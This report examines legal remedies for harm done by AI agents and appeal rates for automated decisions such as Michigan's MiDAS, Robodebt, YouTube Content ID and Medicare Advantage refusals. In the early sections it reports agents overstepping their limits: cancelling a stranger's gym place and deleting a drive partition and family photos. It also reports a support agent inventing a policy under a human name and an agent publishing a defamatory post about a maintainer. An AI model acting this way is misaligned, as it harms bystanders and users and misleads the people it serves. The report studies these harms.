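Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and describes it as an unintended way of achieving his task, whereas the database describes a test. Although the member lost the place either way, a court might care about the difference, because an agent that removes a rival from the queue at least acts for its user's benefit.

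### How often repair fails

The gym case comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They read the news reports behind each result and dropped incidents that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure between an agent and the people around it. Two researchers sorted the rest into 12 types of failure. They also recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's steps (low autonomy, 453) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy, 242).

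The category "no effective repair" covers incidents in which the people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. It contains 42 of the 695 incidents (6%), and 20 of those 42 involved high autonomy. Repair failed in about 8% of all high-autonomy incidents and 5% of the others.

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from that gap, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures. The 6% is also a poor estimate of how often harm goes unrepaired. The researchers used the label only where the reports supported it, so many of the other 653 incidents may have ended without a remedy too, with no journalist following up. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

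The study is more useful for understanding how repair fails. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement the system had produced. For example, Microsoft's Copilot wrongly accused a German journalist of crimes he had covered in his work, and the correction lasted only three days. At high autonomy, the agent had changed something outside itself. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition while clearing a single project's cache, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. In the gym case, the agent had no way to give back the place, and the person who needed the place had no connection with the agent or its user.

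Neither database records who was harmed, so nobody can tell from them how often the victim is a bystander. They also don't record whether anyone could undo the harm.

### Claims by people who dealt with the agent

A seller can usually treat what the agent did as the user's own act. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. The user can't disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected. If a user's agent reserves a $180 room, payable on arrival, and she never turns up, the hotel can hold her to its cancellation terms.

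An article of the model law stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't. Suppose the agent books 180 rooms for one person instead of one room for $180. The hotel ought to notice, so it couldn't demand payment for the other 179. This rule is closer to the dissent in the Quoine case than to the majority, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking. But it applies only in countries that enact the model law and choose to include this article.

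US law has a similar starting point. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no human looked at what they did.

Section 10 of that Act also helps people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's agent. For example, a guesthouse owner might type $18 instead of $180 in reply to an agent's request for a price, and the agent might book at once. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the effect of her message. To do so, she must promptly tell the agent's user, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule.

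The section covers an error by an individual, meaning a human being, so it doesn't help a hotel whose pricing software made the mistake or a user whose own agent misread her request. The ordinary law of mistake applies in those cases.

When a company uses an agent to serve its customers, the company is responsible for what the agent does. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

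The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same position on consumer law in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The CMA's companion guide, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate affected consumers.

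This helps people like Moffatt, who were dealing with a business, but does little for a bystander. The CMA's duties concern how businesses treat consumers, and a private person who sends an agent to book a hotel isn't acting as a business. The agent's provider is a business, but its customer is the user. *Agentic AI and consumers* includes an example of a shopping agent and lists liability for acting outside the customer's instructions among the safeguards, but it doesn't discuss what happens to somebody who gave no instructions.

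#### Payments to the wrong person

If an agent pays the wrong person or pays twice, the payee faces a claim. English and American law generally let someone who paid by mistake recover the money, even if the payment system treats the payment as final, because finality doesn't decide who is entitled to keep the money.

Suppose an agent pays a plumber's $180 invoice twice. The plumber owes the second $180 back. He has a defence if he reasonably took it for a bonus and spent it on a dinner he wouldn't otherwise have bought, but not if he spent it on rent he had to pay anyway.

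A payee who was owed the money has a better chance of keeping it. In 2020 Citibank meant to send some interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but accidentally repaid the whole loan, almost $900 million. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A US trial judge let them keep it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due yet. So if an agent pays a bill that its user told it to hold back, she might have no claim against the supplier, provided the bill was due and the supplier didn't know about her instruction.

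### Why bystanders struggle to recover money

The colleague whose hotel booking the agent cancelled is $120 worse off. He made no mistake, paid nobody and did not rely on anything the agent told him. His most natural complaint is that the user was careless, which is a claim in negligence.

The user may well have been careless, because she gave an agent access to a shared travel account without making sure it couldn't change other people's bookings. ASD now advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly where other users may be involved. The colleague could cite that advice as evidence of what a careful user does.

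But his loss is purely financial, meaning that it doesn't result from an injury or from damage to his property. English and American courts generally refuse to award damages for such losses in negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), the classic English example, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four more batches that it couldn't melt while the power was off.

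Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to claims from an enormous number of people. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Without the rule, every shop that lost a sale during those hours might sue.

The worry is much weaker when the agent cancels one booking belonging to one named person. Some courts have allowed claims where the loss fell on one identifiable person. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue its landlord's builder for business lost through his slow work, although the restaurant had no contract with him. The colleague could argue that his position is similar, since the cancellation was aimed at his booking and the loss was easy to foresee. His claim would face fewer difficulties in France, where no special rule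 excludes claims for financial loss caused by someone else's fault. German law generally excludes such claims unless the harm was deliberate or the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant.

The colleague can't recover on the same basis as Moffatt, whose loss was also purely financial. Moffatt recovered because the airline owed him, as its customer, a duty to take care that what it told him was accurate, and because he had relied on what the chatbot said.

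Accusing the user of deliberately interfering with his contract wouldn't help him much either. English law requires her to have known about the contract and intended to cause the breach. She didn't know the booking existed, and the law has no settled rule for treating the agent's access to the booking record as her knowledge.

The rule on financial loss doesn't bar a defamation claim by a bystander whose reputation suffers. In another case from the study, a volunteer who maintained some software rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. To sue for defamation, he would have to show that the post made a false and damaging statement of fact, and find somebody to sue.

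#### Product liability

New EU rules make it easier to sue the company that made an agent. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can sue without being the buyer and without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

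The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that wasn't used only for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the colleague couldn't claim his $120 under it, however defective the agent was. In one incident in the study, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a computer belonging to its user's wife. If a defect in a newer agent caused the same loss in the EU, she could claim the cost of restoring the photographs.

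The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This could matter in cases like the one at the gym, where the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and used a commercial model from Anthropic. A claimant might have to show that the defect was in the commercial part.

In 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

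#### The claim against the hotel

The colleague's best claim may be against the hotel, which is probably the party least to blame. If his provisional booking was binding, the hotel broke its promise when it gave his room away. It can't rely on a cancellation he never sent or authorised. Contract law compensates purely financial loss, so he could ask for the full $120.

The hotel would reply that the cancellation came through the right account. The UN model law covers cancelling contracts as well as making them because, as UNCITRAL's official guide explains, performing a contract includes changing or ending it. The default rule attributes the cancellation to the agent's user, not to the colleague. But an agreed procedure takes priority over this rule. If the travel account's terms allow the hotel to treat anything sent through it as coming from the traveller, he may be bound by a message he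 never saw.

If the hotel had to pay him, it could try to recover the money from the user. In English law, anyone who claims to act for someone else without permission must compensate those who relied on the claim, even if the claim was honest. If a court treated the agent's message as the user's own, it could find that she had implicitly claimed the right to cancel his booking. The user would then bear the $120 loss, but litigating each of the two disputes would cost far more than that.

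The whole chain fails if "provisional" meant that the hotel could release the room whenever it liked, because then he had no contract for anyone to break.

### Rights to contest an automated decision

European data protection law also lets a person object that a machine made an important decision about them, without having to prove that somebody was careless.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest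 the decision.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the article. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a German credit agency's production of a score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, although the agency argued that only the banks made decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data. Sending her a formula wouldn't be enough, and a company that claims trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh them against her rights.

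Article 22 doesn't require a pattern of decisions, so a single cancelled booking could qualify. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. If the colleague had a binding booking in the EU, he would have a decent argument on this point. The gym member's argument would be weaker, since a place on a waitlist usually carries no legal right and missing an exercise class is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

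The bigger obstacle is that the person running the agent may be a private individual, and the GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". If a woman sends her agent to book a weekend away, the exemption would probably cover both the booking and whatever the agent did to a stranger's reservation. But the Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014) it refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. By the same reasoning, someone whose agent interferes with other people's bookings might lose the exemption, even if she never intended the interference.

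The exemption doesn't protect the provider. A bystander could try to use *SCHUFA* against the provider by arguing that its system really made the decision and the user just went along with it. That would extend a ruling on credit scores far beyond its original subject, and the provider would answer that it only processed data on the user's instructions.

The colleague is better placed than most bystanders because the agent worked through their employer's travel account. If this was a work trip, the household exemption wouldn't apply, and the employer might be responsible for the decision. He could then demand that a human review it, and if that happened in time, he might get the room back. Afterwards, he could seek compensation for his $120 loss under Article 82 of the GDPR, one of the few ways to recover the money that doesn't depend on a contract. He would have to show that the employer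 breached the GDPR and that the breach caused his loss.

The UK loosened these rules in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions using most kinds of data, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let him comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when an employee approves everything without looking. A British colleague could no longer argue that a machine shouldn't have made the decision, but he could still complain that nobody told him about it. The household exemption still applies.

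The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A worker can ask the platform to explain and review an automated decision, and must get a reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

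An equivalent duty to compensate would help the colleague, since nobody can correct a cancellation after the night has passed. But the directive binds companies that organise paid work. If a private user's agent hires a courier and cancels at the last minute, the courier has no claim against the user under the directive, though he does have one against the delivery platform if its software then lowers his pay or suspends him because of the cancelled job.

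### Finding out who ran the agent

All of these claims depend on the victim knowing what happened. The colleague may see only that his booking is gone, and he might blame the hotel's computer, the travel department or himself.

Even people who communicate directly with an agent can fail to realize it is an AI. Wang and colleagues found that in 88 of the 695 incidents, people didn't know they were dealing with an AI or didn't understand its role. The software company Cursor had a support agent that signed its replies "Sam" and invented a policy to explain a login bug. Customers thought the policy was official, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A bystander gets no message from the agent at all. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, but a bystander has no direct interaction with the agent.

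Sellers aren't much better informed. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Of these, 27% said agents had definitely bought from their sites, and another 31% suspected it but couldn't be sure. At large retailers, 40% could confirm it, compared with 16% at small ones. The trade group notes that merchants have no standard way to identify a purchase by an agent. A small hotel probably couldn't tell the colleague that software had cancelled his room.

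He can get some information through existing law. Under the GDPR he can ask the hotel, for free, for the personal data it holds about him and where it came from, and the hotel normally has a month to answer. The answer might show that the cancellation came through the shared account at 2 a.m. In England a court can also order a company that was innocently involved in someone's wrongdoing to reveal who did it, but that wouldn't be worth paying for over $120.

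Someone who knows that an agent was involved still has to work out whom to approach. The AI Incident Database lists the gym agent's user as the one who deployed it, and lists Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator among the developers. The member would also have had reason to complain to the gym and to the company whose booking software contained the flaws. The member might never have learned that this was more than bad luck if the user had not written about the case himself. ABC News reported it in August, more than three months after it happened.

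Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote in a complaint. They wouldn't need access to the agent or to the user's original request. They would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get the action corrected. The complaint would go to whoever holds the record of that action instead of to a general feedback address. The organisation would have to keep the record long enough for someone to discover the harm, but not forever.

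This would remove much of the detective work and limit what the colleague learns about the user, who may not want her workmates to read everything she tells her agent. The identifier has to reach him, though, and the agent's provider may not know how to contact him or even that he exists. The hotel has his email address, so it would make sense for the agent to send the identifier with the cancellation and for the hotel to include it in the notice to him. Booking systems would have to accept and pass on such identifiers, and hotels would have little reason to pay for that change unless card networks, large travel companies or regulators required it.

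The proposal is weakest for agents that people run themselves. The gym agent's user had built his own bot and had no process for handling complaints. Someone who sets up an agent to jump queues is also unlikely to attach a label telling people how to object. A booking system could refuse cancellations from software that doesn't identify itself, but the gym's system did not even stop an agent from cancelling strangers' bookings.

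In ordinary cases, a prompt notice would probably help the colleague more than any of the legal claims. The user is stuck with the room he had booked, and she doesn't like it. If he finds out before that night, he can ask her for it. He might still want it after she tells him about the nightclub, and she may be glad to hand it over if he pays what he had expected to pay.

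## How often are automated decisions appealed, and how often are they overturned?

A right to have a human review an automated decision helps only the people who use it, and most people don't. In the best-documented cases, people appealed between about one in 2,000 and about one in five decisions, and those who appealed often won.

These cases are the closest large-scale evidence on what people do when a machine gets something wrong, though none involved an AI agent. Michigan and Australia used fairly simple programs that compared income records, YouTube's software looks for copied material in videos, and US health insurers use a mixture of software and human reviewers. In Michigan, in Australia and on YouTube, the decision could take effect before anyone objected, as it does when an agent pays for a room. In health insurance, the decision is instead a refusal of something the patient has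 asked for.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS, which could determine that someone had committed benefit fraud without a person reviewing the case. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, so MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud. Martin won her case after a year and a half, and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

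By then the state had often started collecting. It took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Michigan provides especially useful evidence because its unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Another 62,784 cases had led to penalties that nobody appealed, so people appealed about 7% of the total.

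The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The Small Business Association of Michigan puts the total at 43,928 reversals, or 70% of the unappealed cases.

The agency had done even worse in the appealed cases. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's auditor found fraud in just 8% of appealed claims. If that rate held for all 4,955 appeals, the appeals corrected about 4,560 fraud findings, and the review corrected nearly ten times as many. People who appealed were somewhat more likely to have a good case, but most of those who didn't appeal had one too.

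Investigators may have made the findings more accurate. But the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, and the cases it sent them may already have had stronger evidence of fraud. A reversal rate of 44% is also terrible for an accusation as serious as fraud.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The computer had frequently found a real mismatch in the numbers and wrongly treated it as fraud. At an earlier stage, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases, partly because it had often collected none of the penalty.

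Appeals and compensation were slow. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. A class action over the wider damage, such as foreclosures, ended in January 2024 with $20 million for about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period of work shown in those records. Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for eight fortnights, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 18 fortnights of the year. If the tax record showed the whole year as her period of work, averaging would give her an income of about A$460 every fortnight. She had truthfully reported zero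 income while on benefits, but the scheme would treat her as having failed to report about A$460 each fortnight.

Before Robodebt, an official checked the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for more information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how Robodebt replaced this with a process that in most instances ran online with no human involvement. The welfare recipient then had to explain the discrepancy or owe a debt.

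*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled on one of these debts as a tribunal member, uses larger counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). He calculates that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the debts, or about 400.

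Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned averaging and about 114 in which it accepted it, so about 79% went against the government's method. The total would be slightly higher than Carney's, but still below 0.1% of the debts.

Some of the other 21%, who lost their appeals, were probably right, because the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. Kyrou explains that the law allowed the method only as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

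The median tribunal case involving Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took 16 weeks in 2023–24, after Robodebt had ended, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with material that copyright holders have registered. When it finds a match, it files a claim, which lets the copyright holder block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its viewers. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* states that software made over 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023, and people acting for copyright holders made the rest.

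YouTube processed more than 2.2 billion Content ID copyright claims in 2024 (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*). Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims, about 12 million, and 1.13% of the manual ones. Over 65% of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour. In 2025, the number of claims grew to 2.5 billion, and uploaders still won most disputes (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

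The claimant, not YouTube, is the first to judge these disputes. *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant doesn't reply, the claim expires. An uploader can therefore win because the claimant didn't think the video was worth a reply, or lose because the claimant upheld its own claim.

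The low dispute rate is also hard to interpret because the figures don't separate two groups of uploaders who don't file disputes. Many did use someone else's song and have nothing to dispute. Others may have a good argument but earn too little from the video to bother.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for appeals on most online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, including whether it used automation. The user has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms must also publish how often they reverse decisions after complaints and, separately, how accurate they believe their automated tools are.

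### Refusals of medical care

Most of the recent evidence on refused requests comes from Medicare Advantage, a program in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to older Americans. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before some treatments, such as a hospital stay. A refusal can cause serious harm, but it leaves the patient in the same position as before the request, without the treatment.

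Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least partly, while nobody challenged about 3.6 million refusals.

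KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), using partial data for 2025, found that the largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. This doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win since 2024, because the 2024 figures also covered smaller insurers and urgent requests. The insurers took a median of about a day to make a first decision, but they don't have to publish how long appeals take.

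Insurers also don't have to publish how many refusals came from software. KFF thinks the fast decisions partly reflect greater use of AI and electronic systems, but nobody can use these figures to compare a program's accuracy with a nurse's or doctor's.

The results vary a great deal by treatment. In June 2024 the 19 largest insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The US health department's inspector general reports in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that people appealed 18% of these refusals and won 95% of the time. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was worried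 about those who hadn't appealed.

Appeals succeeded only 36% of the time for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to MedCity News (2026). But insurers had refused far more of these requests, 65% and 54% respectively, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care*. The lower success rates could mean that these refusals were more often correct, or that insurers applied the same strict standard to both the requests and the appeals.

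### What an overturn rate measures

An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes in the appellant's favour. It leaves out decisions that nobody appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all decisions.

If people appeal 120 of 1,000 decisions (12%) and win 80% of those appeals, reviewers correct 96 decisions and uphold 24. Nobody reviews the other 880, so the total number of errors could be anywhere from 96, if all of those decisions were correct, to 976, if all were wrong. The appeals alone therefore can't show whether the system gets fewer than 10% of cases wrong, as a defender could claim, or 80%, as a critic could.

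The same calculation for the real cases gives very wide ranges:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Appealed | Overturned | Not appealed | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings, 2013–15 | 73 | 67 | 927 | 67 to 994 |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 885 | 93 to 978 |
| Nursing facility refusals, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 820 | 171 to 991 |
| Automated YouTube claims, 2024 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 994.6 | 4 to 998 |

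The Michigan row applies the auditor's 8% to all appeals, and the YouTube row assumes that automated claims lose disputes as often as claims in general. All four ranges also assume that reviewers decide appeals correctly, which the 114 Robodebt rulings give some reason to doubt.

Only a check of decisions that nobody appealed can narrow these ranges much. Michigan's review included such a check, which puts the total there at about 716 wrong findings per 1,000. The error rate for Medicare Advantage seems to be far lower. In 2022 the same US inspector general published a check of a random sample of refusals from June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two error rates appear to differ this much even though people in both systems rarely appealed and usually won when they did.

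A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. In that case the insurer could have been right to refuse given the documents it had, though the patient still had to wait.

The appeal process can also affect the overturn rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers that run Medicaid plans, for people on low incomes, have no such automatic review. They overturned 47% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may check their refusals more carefully because they know an outsider will review them. If so, a high overturn rate is partly a sign of a good appeal process. An insurer that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate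 of zero, but its patients would be worse off.

A provider that wanted to know how often its agent made mistakes could copy the Michigan review on a smaller scale. Suppose it has the 1,000 decisions above and checks a random 100 of the 880 that nobody appealed. If 30 of them are wrong, the agent probably made about 360 errors in total, give or take 80. That is a much narrower range than the 96 to 976 implied by the appeals alone, and the provider would review fewer decisions than it did for the 120 appeals.

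### Why people don't appeal

Some people never get a proper chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state's auditor found the agency had not given accused people adequate notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Others know about the decision but not the reasons for it. Martin, for example, had mistakenly divided a payment by two, and she could have explained this in a sentence if the agency had told her what the problem was.

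Making appeals free doesn't ensure that people use them. Australians can ask the tribunal to review a social security decision for free, but very few Robodebt recipients did. The Ombudsman notes that people may also lack the capacity or knowledge to seek a review. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond to the scheme's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but officials applied these safeguards inconsistently.

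Even a free appeal takes time. FOX 17 quotes a complaint that people in Michigan took days off work to attend fraud hearings in person, only to have the case dismissed when they arrived. Losing that time is a substantial burden for someone who has just lost a job and is looking for another.

The people least likely to appeal are probably those who most need the money. Carney notes that social security recipients have high rates of poverty, mental illness and disability. The evidence on who appeals comes mainly from inquiries and testimony, because the large datasets count appeals but don't describe the people who make them. Still, people who couldn't answer the first letter were probably underrepresented among those who took the government to a tribunal.

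People seem to appeal more when someone else can do the work. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor can appeal for a patient, and doctors' offices deal with insurers every day. That may be one reason why people appealed refusals there more than 100 times as often as Robodebt cases reached the tribunal. But a legal right to appeal doesn't determine how many people use it, since appeal rates under the same federal rules range from 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may know better what it will approve.

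Being able to appeal may not make people feel better treated. In a large online experiment published in 2020, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways of appealing automated decisions to remove social media content. None made participants see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Participants who wrote appeals contested the particular decision, but also the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which an individual appeal could not change. The experiment predates today's AI agents, and a user who gets $180 back may well feel differently from someone arguing about a deleted post.

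### Small errors by agents

Only about 7% of the Michigan cases went to appeal, even though a false fraud finding can cause someone to lose their house. Many of an agent's mistakes will cost only a few dollars. If someone values her time at $20 an hour, a 15-minute complaint about a $4 charge takes $5 worth of her time, so it isn't worth making even if she is certain to win.

Suppose an update makes an agent add an unrequested $4 breakfast to 50,000 hotel bookings, costing users $200,000 in total. If users complained and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients do, they would get back about $18,600. At the rates for automated YouTube claims, 270 people would complain and about 176 would win, recovering roughly $700 in total. With so few complaints, the provider might conclude that the agent was working well.

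YouTube is probably the better comparison for small errors, because its claims are numerous, automated and often worth little to each person. But an uploader can check whether a video has a claim against it, while the user with the unwanted breakfast may see only a hotel bill slightly higher than she expected. That would lower the complaint rate further.

Agents could also raise the appeal rate. A user could have her agent check every bill and dispute every $4 error, with almost no effort on her part. This would help users with good agents, but it might overwhelm hotels with disputes, including unfounded ones. Hotels would then have a strong reason to let software answer complaints, and someone with an unusual but valid case could find it harder to reach a person.

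The figures from Michigan, Australia, YouTube and the insurers don't cover bystanders like the colleague. Those governments and companies had a record of each person they were deciding about, but a bystander may never get a notice, so bystanders probably complain even less often than these rates suggest.

### Correcting everyone at once

When the same fault has harmed thousands of people, it makes little sense to wait for each of them to complain, because some may not have noticed the fault.

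Robodebt shows that individual appeals can fail to correct a faulty method. The tribunal kept rejecting averaging, but it held first-level hearings in private and didn't publish those decisions. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the tribunal usually published its decisions, but it never did. Kyrou cites a 2018 recommendation against one such appeal because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". People who won no longer owed the money, but the department kept using averaging against everyone else.

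According to Carney, the government also ended one court challenge by cancelling the debt just before the hearing. An agent's provider could similarly give a quick refund to anyone who complains about the breakfast. That would satisfy the people who complained, but the other 49,730 users would never hear about the refunds.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that in 2020 the government finally reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* says the agency paid most of the refunds in late 2020. The government already knew who had paid, so hundreds of thousands of people didn't have to prove anything to get a refund.

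The second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026, instead required people to register. It provides A$475 million for harm that the refunds didn't cover. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026 and said that people who missed it would receive nothing, but the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Even if the government had raised unlawful debts against all of them, they would make up only 29% of the 433,000.

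Two people objected to the registration requirement. One argued that a vulnerable group was unlikely to realise it had to register, especially because the first settlement hadn't required it. The court still found the scheme fair overall. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

Under the robodebt settlement, someone who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without providing further evidence, or ask for an individual assessment, which can bring up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness alone. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for the fixed payments, with individual payments starting in mid-2028. The fixed payment hardly needed a registration step, because the government already had records of who had repaid and how much. It could have asked only people with larger claims to apply, since it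 did not know who had become ill or lost a home because of the debts.

The same division would suit agents. The provider should refund the $4 to all 50,000 users automatically and let anyone with a larger loss, such as an overdraft fee, make a separate claim. To do this, the provider has to know which bookings the fault affected and have a way to pay the users.

Correcting everyone will sometimes give people more than they are owed. Some users ate the breakfast and enjoyed it. Some Robodebt recipients had been overpaid, and a proper calculation showed that they owed at least as much as the government had collected. With $4 charges, checking who deserves a refund would cost more than paying everyone, but if the average loss were $4,000, a provider would have good reason to check individual cases.

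It also matters who pays for a reversal. Australia was returning money it had taken itself, but if the provider of a faulty agent reversed 50,000 hotel payments, the hotels would lose money for breakfasts they had already served. It would be fairer for the provider to pay compensation.

Some mistakes can't be grouped in this way. If an agent adds breakfast to every booking, a program can search for that fault. But if the agent misjudges what "quiet" means to one user, it may never make quite the same mistake again, so she still needs a way to complain about her room.

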